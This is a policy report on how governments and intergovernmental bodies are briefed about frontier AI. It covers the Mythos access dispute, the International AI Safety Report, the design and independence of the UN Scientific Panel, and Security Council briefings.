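# Briefing governments on frontier AI: how intergovernmental meetings learn about new capabilities, and how that shapes their agendas

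## What these briefings are and why governments need them

Governments that meet to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) depend on briefings, which are written or spoken accounts of AI developments for officials who are about to discuss or decide something. In April 2026 Sweden's finance minister, Elisabeth Svantesson, expected AI to come up at an "early-warning meeting" of ministers and central bankers, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. The worry was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic had announced nine days before the meeting but had not released. Several European officials were pressing their American counterparts to share information. Bloomberg Law's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported "far more questions than answers" about Mythos at that week's spring meetings of the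 International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington.

Mythos was at that moment a clear case of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those not yet released. General-purpose AI covers models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only reads X-rays or filters spam. The systems that count as frontier AI change over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models as of March 2025, and none of those would make the list now. This causes trouble for anyone drafting a text, because two delegations can agree on a sentence about "frontier AI" one year and find the next year that it covers quite different systems.

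A briefer is someone who is invited to inform a meeting and does not speak there for a state. The briefers at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A scientific assessment is a report in which a group of experts sums up published evidence for governments, and it takes longer than a briefing. The two that matter most here are the International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the science loses its credibility if governments interfere too much, but policymakers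 have no use for the result if scientists work in complete isolation from governments.

A meeting's agenda is the set of subjects it takes up and the order of importance it gives them, as distinct from what it decides. The order can matter more than the list, because participants who accept the same subjects can still disagree about which should come first. Before the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked capacity-building first (help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions), while most other groups ranked safety first.

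### Why most governments cannot inform themselves

A finance ministry can't find out what a frontier model can do as directly as it can count its own tax receipts, because the model is held by a company. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the preliminary assessment of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). By country, the split was 59 models from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so a ministry can't study the most capable systems by subscribing to the best model on sale.

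Outsiders also cannot rebuild a frontier model to examine it, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets or the security of the model. Some laws now require disclosures, but according to the UN Panel, government experts still "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share".

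Governments learned about Anthropic's Mythos model at different times and in different detail. Anthropic briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Commerce Department and senior federal officials before it announced the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). Outside the United States, only Britain got access. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos and confirmed that it could carry out complex cyberattacks that no earlier model had completed. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times but did not get access because the two sides could not agree on how to share the model. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency had no access either and relied on a conversation with Anthropic employees in San Francisco. These details come from an April 2026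 New York Times article, which the Miami Herald ran as *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*.

Anthropic's reason was that a model this good at finding security flaws is dangerous to share widely, and that the governments and organisations asking for it differed in their ability to test it safely. That argument is serious, but the restriction left a private company deciding which governments could check its claims. Within two weeks, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, objected in a speech that all relevant institutions should have access, as Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026).

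Meanwhile, the claims were in dispute. The security entrepreneur Stanislav Fort showed that eight much smaller models could detect a software bug that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, and The Next Web concluded that Mythos was real but also partly theatre. A government without access to Mythos could read Anthropic's account, Britain's published evaluation and the sceptics' arguments, but it had no way of its own to determine who was right.

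Access alone would not have been enough for most governments, because few employ people who could use it. The UN Panel judges that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the international network of government testing institutes has ten members: nine countries and the European Union. Germany, Europe's largest economy, decided to create an institute only in June 2026. Having an institute also does not give a government the right to access companies' models. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, observes that even the British institute depends on what companies agree to provide, which makes it awkward for the institute to criticise them harshly.

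The United States is better placed than any other government. Its testing centre has agreements with five leading developers, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not specify testing as a purpose of that access. There is therefore an information gap between governments, as well as between governments and companies. The 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, most of them in the global South, are the worst placed. The Panel cites a UN trade agency for that count.

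That leaves the published literature, which anyone can read but which lags behind new capabilities. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. On cyberattacks, its summary cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By April, the British institute had results from Mythos that exceeded those of any earlier model. The report was accurate, but a minister who relied on it at a meeting that month would have had information only up to the previous autumn.

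The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace holds, the length will grow roughly three- to eightfold in the twelve months between annual assessments. The study covers software work and is little help in judging, for example, how chatbots affect schoolchildren, where evidence tends to arrive even more slowly.

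### The evidence dilemma

AI systems gain capabilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to the risks.

Rules based on training compute are a good example of acting too early. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model, and some governments place extra risk management requirements on developers when it exceeds a threshold. It was a sensible proxy for capability while the main way to get a better model was to train a bigger one. Developers then found that they could also improve results by letting a finished model use more computing power when answering, so that it works through intermediate steps first. This can make a model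 more capable without increasing its training compute, and so without crossing the threshold.

How much this counts against early action is debatable. Bengio and colleagues write only that the new technique "may challenge" such thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to make it possible to update the number or replace the metric with a better one. On that view, acting early is less of a mistake than writing a rule that is hard to change.

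Germany is also an example of waiting too long. Britain and the United States had testing institutes, and an international network of them existed from 2024, when evidence that AI could mount serious cyberattacks was still thin. In Germany, the issue drew wide attention only when people began to ask publicly whether someone could use Mythos to attack the country's banks. The government's decision followed in June, about two months after it could have used the staff. This example has limits, since the European Commission belonged to the network and still did not get the model. But assembling staff who can evaluate a model takes a long time, so a government has to start well before it needs them.

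How severe the dilemma is depends on what counts as evidence. If only observed harm counts, officials get evidence only after someone has been hurt. Bommasani and colleagues argue for a wider standard that includes modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies. This lets officials act sooner, but it relies on methods whose errors can go unnoticed until later. Experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are, and a wider standard makes that disagreement part of the briefings.

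Anyone preparing an update should also watch how the dilemma is worded. Bengio and colleagues warn about both acting too late and making rules too early. The UN Panel's executive summary describes the dilemma as needing evidence in order to decide and getting it when "it might be too late", with no matching warning about premature rules. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew the natural conclusion and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He may well be right, but a briefer who uses the Panel's wording has already tilted the account towards action before presenting any findings.

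A good briefing only partly eases the dilemma. It can help officials learn of a discovery sooner and understand how firm the finding is, but it cannot supply evidence that nobody has yet gathered.

### Three effects a briefing can have

A briefing can change what officials know, what a meeting discusses, or what it decides, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

When the Panel published its report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know." This is generous as a claim about every government in the UN, because publication only makes the report available to officials. One would have to ask them whether they read it and understood more afterwards.

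Some testimony suggests that reports on AI influence what international forums discuss. Tanner and colleagues summarise an off-the-record meeting in July 2026 whose participants thought different forums were converging on the same risks, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. Both reports cover job losses, biological threats, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, among other issues. The participants' impressions are weak evidence because the participants are unnamed, but the mechanism is plausible, since officials who have read about the same risks are likely to raise them.

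Decisions are the hardest to trace to briefings. The clearest example is California's frontier AI law, SB 53, whose public reporting provisions cover four categories of risk that draw on the International AI Safety Report and the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Participants at the July meeting also noted that the international report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic harm now appears in Chinese AI law. Experts' categories ended up in the wording of both laws, which can't be shown for most briefings, but both legislatures might have addressed the subject anyway.

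A briefing can have some of these effects without the others. A diplomat who was already worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks may learn nothing from an assessment but still use it to get the subject onto the agenda, because the findings of forty experts are harder to dismiss than a diplomat's own opinion. Another may learn a great deal and still read out the instructions sent from the capital. In May 2026, the framework through which companies report how they manage AI risks was updated alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. A month later, the G7 leaders met at Évian in France, with AI executives as lunch guests, and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the process that the framework belongs to.

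Timing can also mislead. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a statement in which leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The statement came out on 22 September, the day before the Security Council's September briefing, so that briefing did not influence it, though a reader who saw the two together might well assume it had. Earlier briefings may have influenced those leaders.

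### The meetings that receive updates

Five settings recur in the chapters that follow:

- The AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in Britain (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), bring governments together with companies and researchers, and the first of them produced the mandate for the International AI Safety Report.
- The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and had AI executives meet its leaders at Évian in June 2026.
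- The UN General Assembly created both the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states at the table and a second session due in New York in May 2027.
- The UN Security Council, which deals with threats to international peace, held its first meeting on AI in July 2023 and heard from company executives in September 2026.
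- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, supplies updates as well as receiving them: it maintains a database of AI incidents and drew up the scenarios to 2030 in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

Other groupings form around particular texts. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. In November the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), whose signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier models alone. Ministers may also learn of a new model at a meeting about something else. Those who met in Washington in April 2026 had come mainly to talk about a war and an energy shock.

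## Commissioning a standing scientific assessment

The ministers who met in Washington in April 2026 had to improvise because nobody had the job of telling them what a new model could do. States can avoid some of this improvisation by commissioning a scientific assessment published on a schedule. They must decide what it covers, who picks the authors, who reads the drafts, whether governments can change the text and how often it appears. Governments that can change the text find it harder to disown the result later, but their involvement slows the work and gives scientists a reason to distrust it. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel don't let governments change the text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, lets them go through its summaries line by line.

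### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 mandated an evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned the latest edition of the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. Mila, a Montreal research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, supplies more staff.

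The project moved quickly because there was no treaty to negotiate. An interim edition, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came first. The first full report followed in January 2025, fourteen months after the Bletchley summit and in time for the Paris summit. The second came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit, with short Key Updates in between. A weakness of this arrangement is that the series depends on one government continuing to commission it.

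Bengio chairs the report and has "ultimate responsibility" for it. More than 30 people write it, none of whom lists a commercial AI developer as an employer. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior academic advisers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel with members from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Governments choose their panel members, but the members give "technical feedback only", and the writers decide which comments to accept.

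Bengio and colleagues list 18companies among the reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with about 30 civil-society organisations. Companies can catch mistakes about their own models, but they can also dispute the text before any minister reads it. The civil-society reviewers aren't entirely separate from the writers. The non-profit SaferAI, for example, is a listed reviewer and employs one of the three chapter leads.

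The report's promoters often mention that over 100 experts contributed. That figure includes everyone from lead writers to advisers, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, or of the chair. A briefer who tells a meeting that a hundred experts agree with a particular finding is therefore claiming more agreement than the report shows.

For 2026 the chair and writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio writes in the foreword that they did this because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and because the UN Panel would cover the wider ground. That's a sensible division of labour if officials read both reports. A minister who reads only the Safety Report will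 find a chapter on cyberattacks and nothing comparable on biased welfare decisions, and may conclude that experts consider bias less urgent, when the writers had left it to the UN Panel. The choice of scope can therefore shape agendas independently of the report's findings.

#### Why the United States is missing

The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce among its backers. The 2026 list of nominating countries includes China, India, Rwanda and Ukraine, but not the United States. Bengio has confirmed that American officials gave feedback on drafts and then declined to put their country's name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer a request to explain, so it is unclear whether the government disliked something in the text or was pulling back from international agreements in general.

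More evidence supports the second explanation. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and in February it opposed the appointment of the UN Panel. It objected then that the UN was exceeding its mandate, an objection that can't apply to a report that Britain runs. A general reluctance would explain both decisions, though this is an inference from timing.

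Washington's refusal to back the report deprived it of little information, because American companies still reviewed it and researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write it. The refusal did weaken the report politically. Most frontier developers are American, and an American delegate can now answer any finding by pointing out that Washington never backed the report.

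### The UN Panel

The UN moved more slowly. Member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, then spent most of a year arguing about its design. The panel's first report appeared 21 months after the Compact was agreed.

The main dispute was over how much influence governments should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. He says richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments could influence it. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries' bloc, so his account gives one side's view, but the other side's public statements are consistent with it. When the General Assembly adopted the text, the European Union's speaker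 stressed that the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the UN's summary of the meeting.

Both positions had merit. Countries with few AI researchers have reason to fear that an open competition will favour countries with many, but a government that picks an expert can choose someone loyal to it.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, settled the matter with a compromise. The Panel has 40 members, who serve three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General draws up the list of members from an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. He must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed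 country and one from a developing country.

Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied during a five-week call in autumn 2025. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The 40 members appointed are 19 women and 21 men. The United States, China and Germany have two members each.

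#### Two votes six months apart

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United States could have demanded a recorded vote on the Panel, as it did at the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

The US position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The US representative asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and its companion Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

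Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who, he alleged, had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject him alone. Voting on a single list protects members from governments that want to block them individually, even when a member may deserve scrutiny.

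Some governments tried to steer the Panel anyway. At the February meeting, China's representative urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain's representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The resolution had left all of this open because, in Oweke's account, governments could not agree on rules and settled for a vague text.

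The United States has not boycotted the Panel's work. According to Tanner and colleagues, it sent a White House adviser to the co-chairs' presentation of their first report in Geneva in July, and the adviser spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

#### A wide remit and a fast first report

The Panel's remit covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and is much wider than the Safety Report's. But the Assembly confined the Panel to the non-military domain, so its report leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse where it touches on military matters. Anyone briefing the Security Council on AI has to find that material elsewhere.

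The resolution requires the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to produce one summary report a year, with thematic briefs where it sees a need. It also lets the Panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its members' views. The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. It then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online before releasing its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

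That pace left little time for outside criticism. According to the Panel's account of its process, members exchanged views among themselves, with wider consultation of external experts to come after publication. Its first report therefore received less outside scrutiny than the Safety Report, which went through two rounds. The Panel is more representative of the world, though. Its members come from every UN region and have an equal say in the text, while most governments that take part in the Safety Report can only send an adviser.

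States can also influence the Panel without editing its reports. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that opens in September 2027. Governments will have seen one preliminary and one full report by then, so Panel members who want it to survive have a reason to avoid antagonizing too many of them.

An official who finds the same conclusion in both assessments should not count it as two independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites that report as a source.

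### What governments gain and lose by approving the text

The climate panel gives governments a formal role at nearly every stage. A plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure and helps define the questions. Scientists assess the evidence and write the reports, and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment, but most ministers will read only the summary. A full cycle takes six to seven years.

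Governments that approve an assessment's wording are more likely to accept its findings later. A delegation that has approved a sentence about rising temperatures will find it awkward to dispute that sentence at the next negotiation, and officials who have argued over the wording for days at least know what is in the text. The size of this effect is hard to measure, and approval does not bind later governments. Earlier US administrations approved the climate panel's summaries, but the United States has still left the Paris agreement.

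A six-year assessment cycle looks too slow for AI. If the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates that the UN Panel cites, it will grow about a thousandfold in six years. But line-by-line approval takes up only part of that time. Much of it goes into writing very long reports and reviewing drafts repeatedly, so a body that assessed less could ask governments for approval more often.

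The loss of content would be harder to avoid. Where approval needs consensus, any delegation can hold up a sentence until the drafters soften it. Oweke observes that approval has become steadily harder as climate change has become more politicised, and the United States and China are already open rivals in AI. The UN Panel estimates in its executive summary that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture". At least one of the two governments would very likely demand changes to those passages.

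The American refusal to back the 2026 Safety Report partly shows how the designs differ in practice. The chair had final say over the text, so the United States could only withhold its name, and the report came out on time. If the report had needed consensus, the United States could have delayed it past the New Delhi summit or bargained for changes. It might also have supported the final text, and then every government at New Delhi would have started from the same account. Whether a shared account is worth a weaker text depends on what a meeting needs. Agreed facts are very useful to a group negotiating binding limits, but they do little for ministers who want to know about a model released last month.

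### A proposal for a middle course

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Julia Morse, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall tried to get some of the acceptance without the delay. The paper came out four months before the Assembly settled the UN Panel's design. It responded to a first draft of the resolution, which proposed an advisory committee of 40 people and an expert committee of 20.

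Morse and colleagues would have turned the advisory committee into a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. They proposed a norm that countries with leading AI industries always have seats, because a council without them would lack credibility. An expert committee under the council, made up of 15 to 20 people with no current ties to industry or government, would write an annual report. Four working groups on capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and sustainable development would supply the material for the report. Up to three members of each group could have industry ties.

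Under the paper's proposal, the experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council's members agreed to a specific amendment. A state that disliked a passage could add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. The paper borrows the model of an elected council above a technical body from the agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy.

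Under these rules a single government could record its dissent in a footnote but not veto a finding, which would avoid most of the climate panel's trouble. A large bloc could still control the text, since in a council of 40, 27 states could rewrite a finding and 14 could withhold approval. The developing countries' bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If the council's seats mirrored the Assembly, the bloc would hold about 28 of them, one more than it would need to amend the text on its own. The places reserved for each region and for leading AI countries might lower that number, and the bloc's members seldom agree on technical questions. Still, the proposal relies on governments rarely using their power to amend, because a two-thirds majority could replace a true finding with a false one.

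Morse and colleagues argue that the risk is worth taking, because a report governments back will get more attention and have more effect on policy. They also want the experts to set out all credible positions where scientists disagree, which would give officials a better sense of the uncertainty and governments fewer grounds to object.

The Assembly dropped the proposal's separate advisory body, gave states no vote on the text and let the Panel decide on its working groups. The main feature that the proposal and the resolution share is an annual report timed for the Dialogue.

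### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A panel can lack independence even if governments have no hand in its text. One week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it had not shown how the Panel secures its independence from states or industry. All five work at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so they are unlikely to oppose the idea. They say they have no evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but object that readers have to take its independence on trust.

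The Panel is fairly well protected from government influence. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether governments filter its reports as they do the climate panel's summaries, but the resolution contains no such step, and the UN's *FAQ* states that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. That promise is difficult to enforce against someone whose job at home depends on the state, which was Ukraine's worry. Still, one member under pressure has much less power over a text than a government with a veto.

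The secretariat is a weaker point. It sits in the UN's digital technologies office, which has its own policies to promote. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted to give that office sole charge and preferred to spread the work across UN agencies. As a safeguard, the Panel's three drafting assistants, who come from the United Nations University, answer to the Panel on anything of substance. This protects the report's wording better than it protects how others present it. In the UN (2026) press release for the launch, the head of the office, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities in the report as "independently verified", but the Panel's mandate covers synthesising existing research and does not extend to verifying results.

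The criticism is strongest on industry and money. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests to the UN when nominated, and members must keep those disclosures up to date, but the public can't read them. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and with the climate panel, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. They ask the UN Panel to publish its members' declarations, create a standing committee and set rules on when a member must step aside.

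These questions matter in practice because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. CTV News names a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Such members bring knowledge that a panel of academics would lack, and no employer can have more than two people on the panel. But someone reading a passage about Google's or Microsoft's products cannot tell whether those members helped write it.

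The resolution relies on voluntary contributions for funding and requires the UN to make them public. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between cash and in-kind support. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published in September 2026, reported links between the Panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest does not show that anyone changed a finding, but the UN would have been in a better position if it had published the details before the article appeared.

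Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel smoothed over its disagreements. Its mandate includes documenting them, yet the report offers a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member need endorse every point. The objection is fair, although the Panel does list subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, such as whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy. That list shows officials where the evidence is thin, but not where the 40 members disagree or how many are on each side.

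Their charge that the report favours catastrophic risks over everyday harms is harder to support. The report has separate sections on human rights and child safety, and it warns that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". But they are right that the Panel does not explain how it ranked its subjects. It should, because its report feeds directly into a global meeting.

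The Panel and its secretariat could, largely on their own authority, publish the members' interests and a method for handling disagreement before the 2027 report. Other remedies are harder. Tucker and colleagues want states to pay into a common pool so that no product is tied to one government's money, which requires donors willing to give up the credit. They also want records of the deliberations, which might make members more careful about what they say to each other.

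The table compares the three existing bodies with the proposal.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC | Proposal by Morse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Bletchley summit, 2023; Britain commissions the report | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 | Member governments, through a plenary | General Assembly |
| **Scope** | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, outside the military domain | Climate change | Capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, sustainable development |
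| **Choice of experts** | Chair leads over 30 writers; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | Secretary-General proposes 40 from an open call; Assembly appoints them | Governments nominate many of the authors; a bureau selects | Secretary-General proposes 15 to 20; a council of states approves them |
| **Review of drafts** | Outside specialists, state nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | Panel members; wider consultation after the first report | Experts and governments | Council of states, with separate industry and civil-society councils |
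| **Last word** | Chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Governments, line by line, on the summary | Council of 40 states, by two-thirds if consensus fails |
| **Can one state block a sentence?** | No | No | Yes, in the summary | No, but it can add a footnote |
| **Full report** | About once a year | Once a year | Every six to seven years | Once a year |

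## Choosing who briefs a meeting in person

A speech to the UN Security Council may get no outside review, whereas every finding in the International AI Safety Report goes through two rounds of it before a minister reads it. The Council's president invites a speaker, who writes a text and delivers it to ministers and ambassadors soon afterwards. A spoken briefing can therefore cover last month's events, which a reviewed assessment can't, but its quality depends heavily on who is invited.

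Most hosts invite whom they like. France, for example, invited AI executives to lunch when it hosted the G7 leaders in June 2026. The Security Council's rules for guests are written down, and it keeps a public record of what guests say in formal meetings. It has held four formal meetings on AI with outside briefers, so its choices are the easiest to study.

### How the Security Council arranges a briefing

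The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates monthly among its 15 members in English alphabetical order. Presidents usually build their month around a "signature event" on a subject they choose. South Korea chose AI in September 2025, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The United States had done the same in December 2024.

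A president who wants to discuss AI does not have to persuade the other members to make it a permanent agenda item, because the existing heading "Maintenance of international peace and security" is broad enough to cover almost anything. All four meetings took place under that heading.

The president then circulates a concept note, which sets out the meeting's subject and guiding questions. South Korea circulated its note with a letter dated 18 September 2025, six days before the debate. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the note invited states, among other things, to share their approaches to developing and using AI responsibly and to consider what role the Council could play. Delegations can answer such questions from positions they already hold. A chair who wants states to respond to the briefers has to ask questions that depend on the briefing.

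Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure lets it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. In practice the president proposes the names. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript of South Korea's debate, shows how quickly this happens. The president points to a list of speakers, proposes inviting them, hears no objection and moves on. A member could object and force a vote, but it would have to do so in public, and the speaker might already be in the room. The vote would be procedural, so nine votes would decide it and no veto would apply.

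The president's choice of format decides who can reply to the briefers and whether outsiders learn what they said:

- In an open debate, any UN member state may ask to speak. South Korea chose this format, and its debate lasted more than three hours. The president of the European Council was among the speakers from outside the Council.
- In a briefing, the guests speak first and normally only the 15 Council members reply. Britain, the United States and France chose this format for their meetings. It is shorter, but most countries can only watch.
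- An Arria-formula meeting, which takes its name from the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992, is informal. One or more members can convene it without the agreement of the rest, and it produces no decision. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on AI and hate speech. Greece, France and South Korea convened another on how the UN could respond to national and international initiatives on responsible AI, according to the United Nations.
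- In an informal interactive dialogue, Council members talk with guests in private and nobody keeps an official record. The Council held one on 2 September 2026 about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*.

A public meeting can draw the world's attention to a subject, but it is a poor place to test a claim because ambassadors mostly read out prepared statements. In a private meeting they can press a company on a model it has not released, and the company has less reason to be guarded, though no outside expert will hear the answer and correct it. A Council president could hold both kinds of meeting on the same subject in the same month. In September 2026 the Council held both within three weeks, but the private dialogue was about using AI for peace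 work and the public briefing was about the dangers of frontier systems.

### From AI in general to frontier systems

The table lists the four formal meetings, with the numbers under which the UN files its records.

| Date and number | President | Subject | Outside briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 (9381) | Britain | Opportunities and risks of AI for international peace and security | Jack Clark, Anthropic; Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
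| 19 December 2024 (9821) | United States | Artificial intelligence | Yann LeCun, Meta and New York University; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 (10005) | South Korea | AI and international peace and security | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi, Stanford University |
| 23 September 2026 (10228) | France | AI and international security | Yoshua Bengio, UN Panel; Sam Altman, OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Clément Delangue, Hugging Face |

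Automated records are a poor basis for a list like this. The machine transcript of the 2025 debate gives Bengio's name as "Joshua Vencio". Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, an automated report on the 2024 briefing, lists a Professor Jacob T. Schwartz who "did not speak". Schwartz was a mathematician, and LeCun's chair at New York University is named after him.

The UN Security Council's July 2023 meeting covered almost every aspect of AI. Guterres spoke of a potentially "defining moment" for hate speech and disinformation, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

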